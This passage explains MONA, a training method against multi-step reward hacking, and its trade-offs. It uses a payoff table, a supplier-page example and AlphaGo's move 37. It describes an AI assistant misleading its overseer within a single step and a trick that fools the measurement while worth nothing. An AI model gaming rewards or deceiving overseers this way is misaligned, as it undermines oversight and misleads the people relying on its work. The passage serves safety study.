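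MONA also can't stop a system from misleading the overseer within a single step. If the assistant writes a persuasive page about a poor supplier and the buyer approves it immediately, the assistant learns to write more pages like it. If the overseer bases her ratings on how similar actions turned out, later results shape earlier steps again, and the tricks MONA is meant to prevent may return.

The main drawback is that the system passes up good actions when the overseer can't foresee their value.

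| First step | Overseer's forecast | Reward it eventually earns | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary plan | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A trick that fools the measurement | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| A brilliant plan that the overseer can't follow | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Ordinary training leads to the trick, which is worth nothing, while MONA leads to the ordinary plan, which is worth 6. If there were no trick to find, ordinary training would lead to the brilliant plan and MONA would still lead to the ordinary one. MONA would also lead to the brilliant plan if the overseer understood it well enough to forecast 7, so better explanations or an assistant that helps her judge would reduce this disadvantage.

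An AI system can make a valuable choice whose merit experts don't immediately see. In March 2016, in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a 37th move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play it was about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game, but an overseer who rated each move by ordinary expert judgement would probably have marked this one down.
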